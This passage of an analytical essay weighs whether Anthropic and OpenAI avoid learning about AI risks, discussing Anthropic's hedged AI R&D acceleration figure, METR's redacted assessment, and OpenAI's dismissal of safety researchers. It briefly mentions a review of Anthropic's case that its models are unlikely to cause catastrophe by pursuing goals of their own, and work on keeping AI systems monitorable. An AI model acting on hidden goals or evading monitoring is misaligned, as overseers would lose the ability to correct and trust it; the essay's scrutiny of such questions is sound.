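Anthropic acknowledged in the public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version differed. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but wrote that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In November, METR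 wrote that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the company's models at the time posed a low risk of catastrophe.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. When METR later estimated the acceleration as of October, it settled on about 2, but Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. One part of the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on what METR assumed about the difficulty of the test tasks. "Not yet" therefore expressed more confidence than the evidence allowed, and more than Anthropic had expressed in private.

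Anthropic withheld information here. Someone at the company had written that the factor might exceed 2, so the company wasn't ignorant of the possibility. Competition is a poor explanation for leaving that out of the public version, because a rival can't build a better model by learning that Anthropic is unsure of a number. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid suggesting that it had crossed the threshold, or its staff may have cut the qualification without much thought.

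### What Anthropic redacted

Competition explains the redactions from METR's separate assessment of the acceleration much better than motivated ignorance does. Between August 12 and October 29, METR saw training metrics, scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's performance. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

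Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

METR's earlier review of a different part of the August report is a useful comparison. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on goals of their own. Anthropic could have redacted any part of that review or blocked it, but it redacted nothing. A company that mainly wanted to hide embarrassing material would have had good reason to censor this review too. The comparison is imperfect because these reviewers had seen only the internal risk report, so they had fewer trade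 secrets to reveal.

METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

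Underestimating the acceleration of AI R&D evidently doesn't require a motive, since people without Anthropic's commercial interests also guessed too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

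The best evidence of motivated ignorance at Anthropic is the timing of one revision. The company made its research threshold harder to meet in July and listed the new threshold among its policy changes in the August report. A company that wanted to avoid an unwelcome result might well change the definition first. But it would be odd for such a company to give METR eleven weeks of access and then announce that it had met the threshold anyway. The announcement came five days after METR published its findings, so outside scrutiny may have hastened it.

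### The resignation at Anthropic

A researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). One of his colleagues then put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Semafor gives no other reasons for the resignation.

This evidence shows only a dispute about the danger. The quoted warning is about all frontier developers and doesn't accuse Anthropic of refusing to study a danger or concealing one. Amodei, the chief executive, gives a similar estimate, so the researcher wasn't raising a possibility that Amodei denies. The two may have agreed on the facts and disagreed about whether building the technology is worth the risk. The warning also has little to do with cheaper models or court judgments.

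The colleague's remark is a little more informative, because denial in Bénabou's model spreads when people share it with those around them, and at least one person at Anthropic felt free to state a frightening estimate in public. Resignations could weaken that openness over time, since the people most willing to face bad news may be the first to leave.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dispute with three of its safety researchers became public at the start of October. The company said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). A week later it called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).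 The company didn't specify what the researchers had done.

The researchers gave their account in a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that they followed the company's working norms and that staff no longer know what those norms are. All three had jobs that involved uncomfortable questions:

- Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact for its investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. He says the company told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.
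- Jasmine Wang co-led the program on safety cases. According to the letter, she also coined the term "pacing", which the employees' open letter made popular.
- Mikita Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

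Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might share more than the rules allow because he thinks safety requires it, and a company might enforce its rules more strictly when the information is embarrassing. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth, so this evidence is also disputed.

If the researchers are right, OpenAI was punishing people for disclosing information, which would be a form of withholding. It would not show that the company had avoided learning about the attack, because OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

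The dismissals could still lead to ignorance later. Korbak and colleagues worry that the people they used to work with are now afraid to speak openly. If staff stop passing on bad news, executives will know less, whether or not they wanted that. The oversight bodies' response will be worth watching, because they received the letter without having to ask for it and an inquiry would put little burden on OpenAI.

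OpenAI began admitting more outsiders in November, but on tighter terms than it had promised. Altman had pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees. In the pilot program, assessors must work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and follow its rules for discussions with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports safety researchers' complaints that the program falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but is glad the program exists, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to create it. Restricted access could be a sign of either secrecy or avoidance, so it doesn't help us decide between them.

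Later that month OpenAI published data on how well successive models predict text, a basic measure of progress in training. Anthropic had let METR see training metrics but redacted much of what METR learned. The two companies' figures may not be equally sensitive, but OpenAI's decision suggests that competition doesn't force a developer to keep all such data private.

### Where this leaves the charge

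The fourth premise is unproven for Anthropic. The company knew more about its acceleration than it published, and there is no public evidence that anyone there turned down an analysis of a price war, a halt or a ruinous court judgment. Scope and legal caution explain most of what the policy leaves out about money at least as well as a wish not to know does. But neither fully explains why the policy sets no minimum budget for the costly safeguards it promises, so motivated ignorance remains a possible explanation for that gap.

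The evidence on OpenAI is thinner. OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with its framework, and the best evidence about how it treats dissent is a dispute in which the two sides contradict each other. None of the three November and autumn episodes involved Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so they do not justify extending a verdict to those companies.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist, has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Lawmakers could then see whether the company has studied how it would survive a price war or a long halt. Finding such a study would show that the company had kept it private. If they found none, they would still need evidence that someone had proposed one and been refused, because a missing study could also result from inattention. But companies that expect subpoenas tend to put less in writing.

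An outside evaluator could instead copy the free button from the laboratory experiments by offering to run a reverse stress test at no charge and give the results only to the company's board and lawyers. The company wouldn't have to publish anything or change its safety framework, so scope and secrecy would be poor reasons to decline, and legal caution would be a weaker reason than before. Executives who thought the dangers remote would lose only some staff time by agreeing. If a developer refused even then, the charge of motivated ignorance would be much more convincing.
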